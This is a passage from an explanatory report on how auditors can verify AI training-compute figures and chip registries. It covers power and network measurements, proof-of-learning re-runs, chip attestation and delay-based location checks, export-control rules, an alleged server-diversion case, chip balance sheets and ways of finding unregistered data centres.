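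A run's compute is hard to total from hardware records when the run is spread over several sites. If the fictional developer had used 10,000 chips at each of five data centres, each site's records would show about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the auditor would have to add them up. The model-based estimate does not depend on where the chips were. If it is much higher than the sum of the known sites, the auditor may have missed a site.

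### Job logs, bills and staff

Both estimates depend on numbers from the developer, so if it falsifies them consistently, the estimates will agree but be wrong. An auditor who suspects this needs evidence that the developer does not control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent "layers" of such evidence: security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers are meant for agreements between states about runs on thousands of chips over several months, but an auditor could use most of them to check a company.

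Checking job logs and bills requires the least access. A job log records which chips worked on a task and when, but the developer can edit its own copy. If the developer rented the chips, the cloud company has separate records for billing and performance monitoring. For the fictional run, the bill should show 72 million chip-hours. The chips could have performed at most 2.6 × 10^26 operations in that time, which sets an upper limit on the run's compute. The bill can also expose an implausibly low figure. If the developer had reported 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have to explain a utilisation of 12%, well below the usual range.

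The auditor has to trust the cloud company, which is harder to justify if the developer owns the company or the company has a large stake in the developer. A developer can also split a run between several cloud companies so that no single bill shows its full size. This check works today where the auditor has a legal right to the records, but Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for the data as proof of compliance.

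Interviews and whistleblower programmes also need no new technology. An engineer who ran the job knows roughly how long it took and how many chips it used, and could know about discarded samples that logs may not show. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. But the result depends on how many people know the truth and how loyal they are to the developer, as Baker and colleagues point out.

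### Power and network measurements

An auditor with access to a data centre's electricity records can check the hardware estimate without seeing the developer's code. Suppose each chip in the fictional run, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.2 kilowatts. The 50,000 chips then draw 60 megawatts and use about 86 gigawatt-hours in 60 days. If the developer had recorded only 30 days of training, it would have to explain the other 43 gigawatt-hours.

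A power meter shows that the chips were busy, but not whether they were training the registered model, training a different one, or serving customers' requests. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to identify the type of work from power use alone if a state were trying to hide it. Temporary access to the code could help, because the auditor could run known programs and record how much power each one draws.

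Network taps give better evidence. Chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly, and a tap copies this traffic so that the auditor can check whether it fits the run the developer declared. The tap would read sensitive data, so the developer and the auditor both have to inspect it to make sure it doesn't leak information or give false readings.

Ordinary electricity meters are good enough today for a rough check on a cooperative company. More secure versions are still at the research stage. In 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that researchers had not yet worked out how to predict the power a given job should draw, or how to confirm from network traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job.

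Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting that combines these measurements. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the auditor verifies as much of it as possible, and the data centre then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. A developer that understates a run has to record the missing hours as some other kind of work. A site with 50,000 chips has 438 million chip-hours in a year. At 40% utilisation, 69 million of them would be enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so the auditor would have to verify at least 84% of the hours to rule out an understatement of that size.

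### Re-running random segments of training

An auditor can repeat part of the training if they have the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced the idea as a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model themselves. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, together with the settings and the order of the training data. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training steps that followed and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

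Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out, so the auditor repeats only a sample. *SciCheck* (2026), a method for scientific research, adds a safeguard against cheating. At the end of each pass through the data, the researcher publishes a commitment to all the checkpoints from that pass. A public source of random numbers then determines which segments the verifier will repeat, so the researcher cannot prepare just those. Rounding on the chips makes a repeated segment differ slightly from the original, so the verifier measures the difference relative to how far the model's weights moved during the segment.

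If a developer has falsified a fraction f of the segments and the auditor repeats k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is about

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 5% of the segments are false, checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the fictional run has 10,000 segments, re-running 59 takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which 1,000 chips could perform in about 18 days at 40% utilisation. Crude understatement is much easier to catch. If the developer recorded only half of the steps in every segment, a single re-run would probably end well short of the next checkpoint.

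When this check works, it shows that the recorded steps lead from one checkpoint to the next, and the auditor can multiply the number of steps by the operations in each to get the total. The auditor must still confirm that the first checkpoint was untrained, or the developer could leave out an early part of the run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way for the developer to commit in advance to the random seed used in training, which helps with this. The last checkpoint must also match the released model. Even then, repeating the training steps does not show how many synthetic samples the developer generated and threw away.

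Storing the checkpoints is another problem. A checkpoint of the fictional model, with the data needed to resume training, might take 6 terabytes, so 10,000 would need 60 petabytes. In *SciCheck* the researcher can delete most checkpoints after each pass through the data. But large language models are often trained on much of their data only once, so their developers would more often have to make commitments and let the auditor draw segments.

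The developer has to trust the auditor with its data and weights, or both have to trust a secure data centre where the re-run takes place. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". The auditor also has to trust whoever runs the random draw. A captured agency could tell the developer in advance which segments to prepare, so the agency should not control the draw.

Researchers have not yet shown that re-running can withstand a determined developer's attempts to deceive it at the scale of the largest models. Choi and colleagues reported that their procedures caught all the attacks then known in proof-of-learning research. Reuel and colleagues nevertheless list both scale and resistance to false proofs that are easy to produce as open problems. A voluntary trial on a smaller run would be a sensible next step, but a successful re-run should not yet outweigh contradictory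 bills or power records.

### Signed measurements from the chips

In principle, the chips could measure training compute themselves. Each chip would keep a log of its work and sign it with a key held inside the chip, a form of attestation. The log could contain the number of operations, the times and a short code for the model weights in memory at that moment. The auditor would check the signatures and add up the operations in the logs that belong to one model. The auditor would then not have to guess utilisation, and the method could cover runs spread over several sites. It would also show how much compute went into generating discarded samples, if the log separates this from other work.

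The auditor would have to trust the chip maker, the software that counts the operations and the secrecy of the keys. Someone who extracted a chip's key could use it to sign false logs. The risk is greater if the government that holds the registry can pressure the chip maker. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification systems can concentrate information and power. If the same technology can switch off or restrict chips, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

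Baker and colleagues say that versions of the necessary security features are already common, because they also protect against cyber-attacks. But they say that using these features to verify what code a chip ran, and where its model and data were, is still an unsolved problem, and they warn that insecure chips may need replacing. Erben and colleagues likewise judged in 2025 that the technology for a complete system of on-chip logs was not yet available.

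Adding a separate secure processor could avoid replacing every chip. Scher and Thiergart describe one that sits beside the AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for the auditor to compare with the declared job. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

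Even perfect signatures would cover only the chips whose logs the auditor receives. If the fictional developer used 60,000 chips but handed over logs from only 50,000, every signature would be valid and the total would still be a sixth too low. To detect this, the auditor needs a reliable list of which chips exist and where they are.

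## Checking chip records against the hardware

The United States may soon have a government record of individual AI chips. The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders are attaching to the annual defence bill, would let the Commerce Department record the location and current end-user of every advanced AI chip that leaves the country. On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the final package, according to the journalist Maggie Eastland, but Congress had not yet released or passed the package. Her unnamed sources said that negotiators had made only minimal changes, so the final text is probably close to the version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

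Under the June version, Commerce has a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, which must show whether someone has illegally diverted them to a country such as China. Inspections at the buyer's site would qualify, as would timed signals that show roughly where a chip is. Commerce could also accept periodic "attestations" (declarations signed by people, not chips) from a US company that it still controls all its chips, or any other method Commerce finds reliable.

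The bill permits but does not require Commerce to keep the record. Commerce may require anyone from the chip's designer to its distributor to supply the information. The bill also does not direct Commerce to apply any of its requirements to chips inside the United States, so the country with the most AI chips would keep a record only of those it exports.

Congress's own auditors could examine this record, but researchers and other outsiders would have almost no way to see it. Commerce must report to congressional committees on the security mechanisms after 210 days and then once a year, and each report may have a classified annex. It must also give the committees 30 days' notice, with a quantitative analysis, before it waives the requirements. No report has to cover whether the chip record is accurate. The bill also applies two sections of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. One lets Commerce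 withhold much export-control information from the public, though not from Congress or the Government Accountability Office. The other exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual law on court review of agencies.

### Remote access and the end-user field

A chip can be at its recorded address while someone the record does not name uses it remotely, because data centres rent out computing power over the internet. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop companies from using such rentals to get round export restrictions (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, and the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

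An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in, or with a parent in, China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out this threshold. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers counts for about 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the same figure from TechCrunch. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP.

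The threshold applies to the combined total across linked data centres. A Chinese customer that rents 200 H100s at each of five linked sites is over the limit, although no single site's records would show it. An auditor checking the end-user field therefore has to add up each customer's chips across linked sites.

The rule should also produce records that auditors can use. Exporters must obtain and keep records of how the foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre also needs authorisation if it starts serving restricted customers after the chips arrive, so an end-user entry that was true at export can become outdated. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too. The law firm Morrison Foerster's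 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for users with US headquarters if the exporter reports the transaction. An auditor with access to those reports could compare them with the chip record.

All of these records are documents, however, and anyone willing to smuggle chips is probably willing to forge a document.

### How false papers can survive an audit

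In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro, an American server maker, with conspiring to divert AI servers to China, as the Department of Justice announced in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors have to prove the charges in court. The company is not a defendant (Supermicro, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026).

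Prosecutors allege that an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025, and that false documents named it as the end-user. A logistics company then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million of servers allegedly took this route over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and started audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment alleges that one defendant arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases. For an audit in August 2025, the group allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working dummy servers. Before a Commerce Department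 inspection that December, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, then moved them to the dummies. A surveillance camera recorded them.

If the allegations are true, the purchase orders, end-user statements, leases and serial numbers on the boxes could all have matched. An auditor who compared only these records would have passed a warehouse with no working servers. Trying to switch on one machine would have exposed the fraud, and checking the electricity bill might have exposed it too.

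Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual smuggling pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China. By the time anyone checks, the shell company is gone. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

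An auditor should also be careful with chip counts made by the seller. US and Singaporean authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips, which it denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company studied Megaspeed's installations and "counted every one" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). That count could be good evidence, but Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). An auditor should ask for the serial numbers, sites and dates behind such a count and repeat part of it.

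### Serial numbers and signed replies

Serial numbers are the easiest place to start, because a computer can check all 2,000,000 in the fictional registry in an afternoon. The auditor compares them with the chip makers' production and sales records. If two entries have the same serial number, at least one is wrong. An entry is also false if the maker never issued its number or issued it to a different type of chip. Repair records can help too, because repeated repair requests from a workshop abroad suggest that a chip registered in the fictional country is not there.

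Matching records show only that the maker once produced such a chip. To test whether the operator still has it, the auditor can use attestation. The auditor sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its private key, and then checks the signature against the maker's list of keys and serial numbers. Because the number is new each time, the operator cannot replay an old answer. A dummy server with a false label also fails the test because it lacks the private key.

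Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does some of this. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about 5% of the fictional registry. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), a program on the customer's servers collects data and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program works with the H100's generation, Hopper, but offers signed attestation only for the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Data from an H100 is therefore less trustworthy in this system, even though other developers have demonstrated signed location checks on H100s.

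A chip that doesn't reply isn't necessarily missing. The operator may have switched it off, kept it as a spare or put it on a network with no outside connection. The auditor should list the chips that don't reply and include some of them in the site visits. A valid reply shows that the chip exists and is running, but not where it is or who is renting it.

If a captured agency could persuade the chipmaker to issue extra keys, the two could also register chips that do not exist. This would be odd for most agencies, but it could hide a diversion, because the fake chips would be counted in place of real ones sent elsewhere.

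### Location by signal delay

The time a chip takes to reply limits how far away it can be. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to come back. If the round trip takes t seconds and the signal travels at speed v, the distance d satisfies

d ≤ v × t / 2.

Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so if a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach a chip and return, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A round trip of 1 millisecond puts it within 100 km.

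A dishonest operator can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is ambiguous, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Cables also rarely run in a straight line, so when the operator is honest, the chip is usually closer than the maximum distance calculated from the reply time.

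Signals travel faster by radio and in newer hollow-core fibres, at close to 300,000 km a second. If a state could build its own links, the auditor should assume this higher speed, which raises the maximum distance for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 km. That limit is still tight enough to check compliance with some export controls. Kuala Lumpur is more than 1,500 km from the Chinese mainland, so a chip that replies to a landmark there within 10 milliseconds is not in mainland China.

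For a domestic registry, the method is much less precise. It could show that a chip is in the right part of the fictional country, but not which of two data centres 30 km apart houses it. The time the chip takes to sign makes the location even less precise. If signing takes 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip is actually within 600 km in ordinary fibre. The auditor can subtract those 4 milliseconds only if the operator cannot make the chip sign faster.

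The weak point is that a smuggler could extract the key from a chip and copy it to a computer near the landmark, which could then answer while the chip runs in another country. Whoever runs the landmarks can also report false delays, so an auditor who doubts the registry holder should run some landmarks independently and ask for the raw delay measurements. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will verify locations during government inspections. Tom's Hardware described an earlier version that estimated location from network delays and data about the chips. Until Nvidia publishes the method, outsiders cannot judge how easily an operator could fool it.

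Cost is a weaker objection than the industry has suggested. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that the software update would cost less than $1 million and that 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. In 2025 industry bodies, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a study of whether they would work. A stronger objection may be that foreign buyers who distrust American tracking could turn to Chinese chips. Measuring delay should worry these buyers less than GPS would, because it gives only a maximum distance and does not read the customer's data.

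### Visiting a random sample of chips

If the chips at a site do not respond to signals, an auditor has to go there to find out what is happening. The auditor should choose entries from the registry, find those chips in the racks, switch them on and request signed replies on the spot. The auditor should also choose machines on the floor and look them up in the registry, to catch unregistered ones.

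The auditor should wait as long as possible before telling the operator which chips it has chosen to check. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims legal expertise, mainly criticizes the bill for mentioning "periodic" inspections without requiring random or short-notice ones. An operator who knows the date can move things before the inspectors arrive. The bill allows Commerce to require surprise visits in its regulations, and the alleged preparations in the Supermicro case are a good reason to do so.

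Suppose 1% of the fictional registry's 2,000,000 entries are false and scattered across the country. By the same formula used for catching falsified training segments, an auditor who checks 299 chips at random has just over a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. If all 299 chips are where the registry lists them, the result supports the claim that at least 99% of entries are accurate. If one entry is wrong, the claim fails this test, and the auditor should not draw more chips until the result improves. An auditor who wants to allow one error should decide that beforehand and check 473 chips.

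Even this seemingly small number of checks would require a lot of travel. If the chips are spread evenly over the fictional registry's 150 sites, 299 random ones will be at about 130 of them. Remote attestation and delay measurements can cover most of a scattered sample much more cheaply, so inspectors would only need to visit chips that fail to respond.

An auditor who can visit only 30 sites faces a different problem if the false entries are concentrated. Suppose all 20,000 are at two sites, with 10,000 at each. The chance that 30 randomly chosen sites include at least one of those two is

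1 − (120 × 119) / (150 × 149) ≈ 0.36.

The auditor would therefore miss both sites almost two times out of three. It would take 117 visits to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Checking more chips at each site would hardly help, so the money is better spent on visiting more sites. At a bad site, three quarters of the entries would be false, and three random checks would find a false entry 98% of the time.

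Other evidence can help the auditor choose which sites to visit. An operator may use too little electricity or lease too little space for its recorded chips, or many of the chips may not respond. If such signs narrowed the search to 40 sites that included both bad ones, an auditor who visited 30 of them would have a 94% chance of finding at least one bad site. But a well-prepared smuggler will try to avoid these signs, so the auditor should keep some visits for sites chosen at random from the rest of the list.

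Nvidia also plans to inspect chips at customers' sites after shipment. According to TechRadar, it has not announced what happens to a customer who fails an inspection. The inspections could give an outside auditor a useful second count of the chips if the auditor can choose some of the sites and see the results before the registry holder does.

### A chip balance

To measure how many chips are missing from the registry, which none of these checks does, the auditor can borrow a method from the control of nuclear material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency take the amount of material at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with the amount present at the end. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". It should be zero where a plant handles separate items such as fuel assemblies, but measurements of powders and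 liquids always have some error, so for those inspectors compare the difference with the error they expect.

Proposals for tracking AI chips often refer to this nuclear precedent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry that records each chip's owners from production onwards. Its purpose is to help governments pause dangerous training runs, but a production record would also give auditors a starting figure that does not come from the agency they are auditing.

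The table shows the fictional country's balance over one year. Its values are assumptions, and the standard error is the typical size of the error in each figure.

| Item | Accelerators | Where the figure could come from | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,400,000 | Last year's count at the sites | 14,000 |
| Acquired | + 750,000 | Chip makers' sales, customs data | 22,500 |
| Exported | − 40,000 | Customs data, export licences | 4,000 |
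| Retired | − 60,000 | Recyclers' certificates | 12,000 |
| Expected stock | 2,050,000 | Calculated from the lines above | 29,400 |
| Registered stock | 2,000,000 | The registry | None (an exact count of entries) |

The registry is missing 50,000 chips. If they are H100s running at 40% utilisation, they could perform 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, according to the hardware formula for training compute. One developer with all of them could pass New York's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about two months.

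The gap may also result from errors in the estimates. If the errors in the table are independent, the standard error of the expected stock is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 29,400. The 95% confidence interval for the true gap is then −7,600 to 107,600, where a negative gap means the registry has too many entries. Because the interval includes zero, the auditor cannot conclude from these figures alone that any chips are missing.

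Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of chips acquired, so the auditor should improve that figure first. Customs categories often group AI servers with other computers, so makers' sales records are better, and exporting countries' records can supply a second figure. Importing countries may start to collect their own records. The Vanguard USA reported that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. If better records cut the standard error for acquisitions from 22,500 to 7,500, the 95% range for the gap narrows to between 10,200 and 89,800. That range excludes zero, so the agency would need to explain the gap.

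### What a gap in the balance can mean

The gap of 50,000 chips may have an innocent explanation. The fictional country acquires about 2,050 chips a day, so 50,000 arrive in about 24 days. If operators have 30 days to register new chips, the whole gap could be chips that aren't due for registration yet. Chips may also be in warehouses or belong to owners whom the law exempts. An operator may have entered the number of servers, which usually hold eight accelerators each, instead of the number of accelerators. The auditor should rule out these causes before accusing anyone of hiding chips.

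If the gap remains, smugglers may have taken the chips abroad, or someone may be using them in an unregistered data centre. The balance cannot distinguish between these cases or show what the chips were doing. A separate balance for each type of chip would be more informative, because 50,000 older A100s, which run at about a third of an H100's speed, would not reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

The expected and registered totals can also agree when an operator is hiding chips. For example, an operator could hide 50,000 chips by reporting them as scrapped. To test for this, the auditor can sample retired serial numbers and ask the recycler for evidence that it destroyed those chips. A signed reply from a chip reported as scrapped would be stronger evidence, because it would show that the chip still works.

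An audit can also miss chips that were already unregistered at the start of the year. If the auditor takes the opening stock from last year's registry, those chips are missing from both sides of the balance, so the balance will never reveal them. The first balance therefore needs a physical count or a reconstruction from several years of sales. Someone who removes 10,000 chips a year can also stay within each year's margin of error. The auditor should keep the yearly gaps and add them up, since random errors should partly cancel while the total from a steady diversion keeps growing.

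The most useful next step is to repeat the balance with serial numbers. The auditor lists the chips that makers sold into the fictional country and removes those that operators have exported, retired or registered. This leaves a list of individual chips and their last known buyers. The auditor can then ask each buyer to send a signed reply or allow a visit. Some buyers will have filed late. If a buyer was a shell company that no longer exists, the auditor will have only its last address and will need to look for the data centre.

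## Finding training runs, models and data centres missing from the registry

A list of unaccounted-for chips does not show where they are now or what anyone trained on them. An auditor looking for a missing data centre, model or training run has to start outside the registry, because the registry contains only what somebody reported.

The auditor therefore needs a second list of training runs, compiled without using the registry. Any run on that list but missing from the registry is a possible violation that the auditor can follow up by name. The auditor can also use the overlap between the two lists to estimate how many runs are on neither.

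### Estimating the total from two lists

Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some, release them and check what share of the next catch is marked. Statisticians use it to estimate how many people a census missed.

Suppose the registry has 80 runs, the outside list has 50, and 40 runs are on both. The registry then contains 40 of the 50 outside runs, or 80%. If it also contains 80% of all runs, the total N is

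N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 80 × 50 / 40 = 100,

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of runs on both. Together the lists contain 80 + 50 − 40 = 90 different runs, so about 10 are on neither. The registry lacks about 20 runs, but the auditor can name only ten of them.

The estimate is imprecise because the numbers are small. Its standard error is about 5 runs, so the 95% range for the total is roughly 90 to 109, with between zero and 19 runs on neither list. The auditor may not need the estimate, though, because confirming four of the ten named runs is enough to disprove the claim that the registry is missing at most three.

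The estimate is also sensitive to mistakes in matching. Developers often use internal code names, so a run may have one name in the registry and another in the press. If the auditor overlooked five matches, m would fall to 35 and the estimated total would rise to 114. Mistakes in the outside list can also inflate the estimate. If five of the ten unmatched runs turned out to be below 10^25 FLOP, the outside list would shrink to 45 and the estimated total would fall to 90. The auditor should therefore investigate all ten unmatched runs before publishing a total.

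Copying between the lists makes the registry look more complete than it is. If the outside list had included ten more runs copied from the agency's own publications, the registry would contain 50 of the outside list's 60 runs and the estimate would fall to 96. Anyone who tracks AI models will naturally read an official list once one exists, so the auditor should trace each outside entry to its source and remove those that came from the agency.

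Large projects are more likely than small ones to be on both lists, which also lowers the estimate. Suppose the auditor compares the registry's 150 data centres with an outside list of 60, and 54 are on both. The formula gives 167 sites. Separating them by size gives a different answer:

| Sites | In the registry | On the outside list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50 | 40 | 39 | 51 |
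| Small | 100 | 20 | 15 | 133 |
| All, estimated together | 150 | 60 | 54 | 167 |

The separate estimates add up to about 185 sites, and nearly all the missing ones are small. An auditor with only the combined figure would underestimate the number of missing sites by about half and might look for them in the wrong place.

### Lists of published models

Most large models come with a paper, a technical report or at least an announcement, and outsiders collect these. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a public database of 3,731 models, with a field for nearly everything an auditor would want to compare. Many of the fields are empty:

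| Field in Epoch AI's database | Share of models with an entry |
|---|---|
| Developer's country | 98% |
| Parameters | 64% |
| Training compute | 38% |
| Type of chip | 32% |
| Number of chips | 23% |
| Training time | 15% |
| Utilisation | 2% |

The list is therefore much better for checking whether a developer's model is in the registry than for checking the compute figure recorded there. The percentages cover decades of research, including many small academic models, so they may not hold for models near 10^25 FLOP. For large models, a more useful field marks 521 models as having used, or possibly used, 10^23 FLOP. An auditor can start with those 521 and rule out any that are clearly too small, instead of relying on the 1,429 models with a compute figure.

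Epoch AI adds a model to its database only if there is reliable documentation that the model exists, according to *Inclusion*. The staff aim to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent models can take months. An auditor testing the registry as it stood on 31 January 2027 should therefore use a copy of the database from later in 2027 and keep only the runs that ended in 2026. The database's coverage is most thorough for language and vision models since 2018, and probably worse for specialised fields such as audio. When a developer has released several versions of a model, the staff prefer to list the one that used the most compute, so smaller versions above the threshold may be missing from it.

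The database lists models, while the fictional registry lists runs. If a developer abandoned a run, or used it to build a model for internal use, the database will usually have no entry for it. Published models are therefore a good way to check whether the registry contains every released model, but not whether it contains every run.

Published runs are also more likely than unpublished ones to be registered, because a developer that hides a run from the agency will not write a paper about it. The ten unmatched runs in the example are therefore more likely to come from developers who misunderstood the rules than from those who set out to evade them.

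### Satellite images, permits and power connections

Data centres are harder to hide than training runs because they need land, cooling and electricity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its staff find them by first checking news, company announcements and social media, then looking for the buildings in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings they found with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. While examining a Meta data centre in the New Albany Business Park, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about.

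From above, a modern AI data centre differs from a warehouse or factory because it combines large cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show when builders cleared the land and put up the walls. To count the fans, the auditors buy commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

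Permits provide some details that the images don't show. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally require an air-quality permit, and the application may give the owner, the address, the number of buildings planned and the capacity of each generator. Many local governments, but not all, put these documents online, and practice outside the United States varies even more. Permits also record only what is planned. Microsoft paused the second phase of a Wisconsin data centre in January 2025, so an auditor relying on old plans could report an unbuilt site as missing from the registry.

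At its launch, Epoch AI's list of data centres covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The range is wide partly because the world total is itself an estimate, which Epoch AI takes from its own database of chip sales.

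These percentages measure computing capacity, so a few giant sites account for much of them. Epoch AI warns that its list misses many data centres below 100 megawatts. At the 1.2 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, a 100-megawatt site holds about 83,000 accelerators, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in less than four days if they were H100s. The average site in the fictional registry needs only 16 megawatts, so an auditor there could not rely on Epoch AI's list alone and would have to repeat the search for smaller sites.

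The list also mostly excludes sites that opened before 2024. Epoch AI's separate database of more than 500 GPU clusters may cover some of these, but it was last updated in March 2026. Auditors can also compare the registry with Epoch AI's estimates of who owns which chips. If a company seems to own 90,000 accelerators but its registered sites hold 60,000, the auditor can ask the company where the rest are.

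To estimate a site's size, the staff count the cooling units and fans, calculate how much heat they can remove, and infer how much power the computers use. At a Google building in Omaha, they estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where they could check their estimates against another figure, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. But they had adjusted their model using some of the same data, so the error at a new site is probably larger. Their broader analysis suggests that 80% of power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site estimated at 16 megawatts would then probably have between 9,500 and 18,700 accelerators. Estimates this precise can show that a whole site is missing from the registry, but not that the operator of a registered site has left out a fifth of its chips.

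Occasional errors are much larger. For the Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the staff first misidentified the type of cooling equipment and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans outside. A developer that wanted to hide a data centre could copy this design, at least until its chips ran too hot for the design to cool.

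The auditor should check whether two outside lists are independent of each other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements. But the study itself draws on Epoch AI's project, to which its author contributed, so a site missing from Epoch AI's data may well be missing from the study too.

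Electricity records could help auditors find data centres that nobody has noticed. Epoch AI has found many data centres in announcements of large new power users from MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States. It gives no figure for the share of data centres this source covers. An auditor with a legal right to grid records could ask for every connection above 5 megawatts and use satellite images to rule out factories. The auditor should include old connections, since someone could install chips in a disused smelter that already has a power line. A site with its own gas turbines may have no grid connection at first, but in the United States the turbines need an air-quality permit.

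None of this shows what the chips are doing or who is using them. Epoch AI's staff say that even with a perfect analysis of a site, they often cannot tell which company uses it, because AI developers keep many of their rental agreements secret.

### Cloud companies and whistleblowers

Cloud companies know who rents their chips and for how long. A registry law could require developers to report their training runs and cloud companies to separately report their largest customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a limited version of this, under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained certain large models.

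A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, but a developer could stay below a reporting threshold of 7 million hours by splitting the run between four companies that rent out chips. A threshold of 1 million hours per quarter would catch a run split evenly between four companies within one quarter. It would also catch every customer that keeps about 460 chips busy for the whole quarter, including businesses that only run finished models for their users, so the auditor would still have to find out which customers trained anything.

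Customers can also rent through subsidiaries or resellers, so the auditor has to add up the hours by owner. Developers that train in their own data centres will not be on the list unless the law makes them report their own use.

The auditor can use the registry to test how complete the cloud companies' reports are. If 60 of the 80 registered runs used rented chips, and the cloud reports include the customers behind 54 of those 60, the reports cover 90% of registered runs on rented chips. They probably cover a smaller share of unregistered runs.

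Whistleblowers can reveal projects that never appear in business records or satellite images. If each person who knows about an unregistered run independently has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is 45% with 30 such people and 95% with 150. The 2% is only an assumption, and colleagues influence one another's decisions, so a loyal team of 150 could easily keep quiet.

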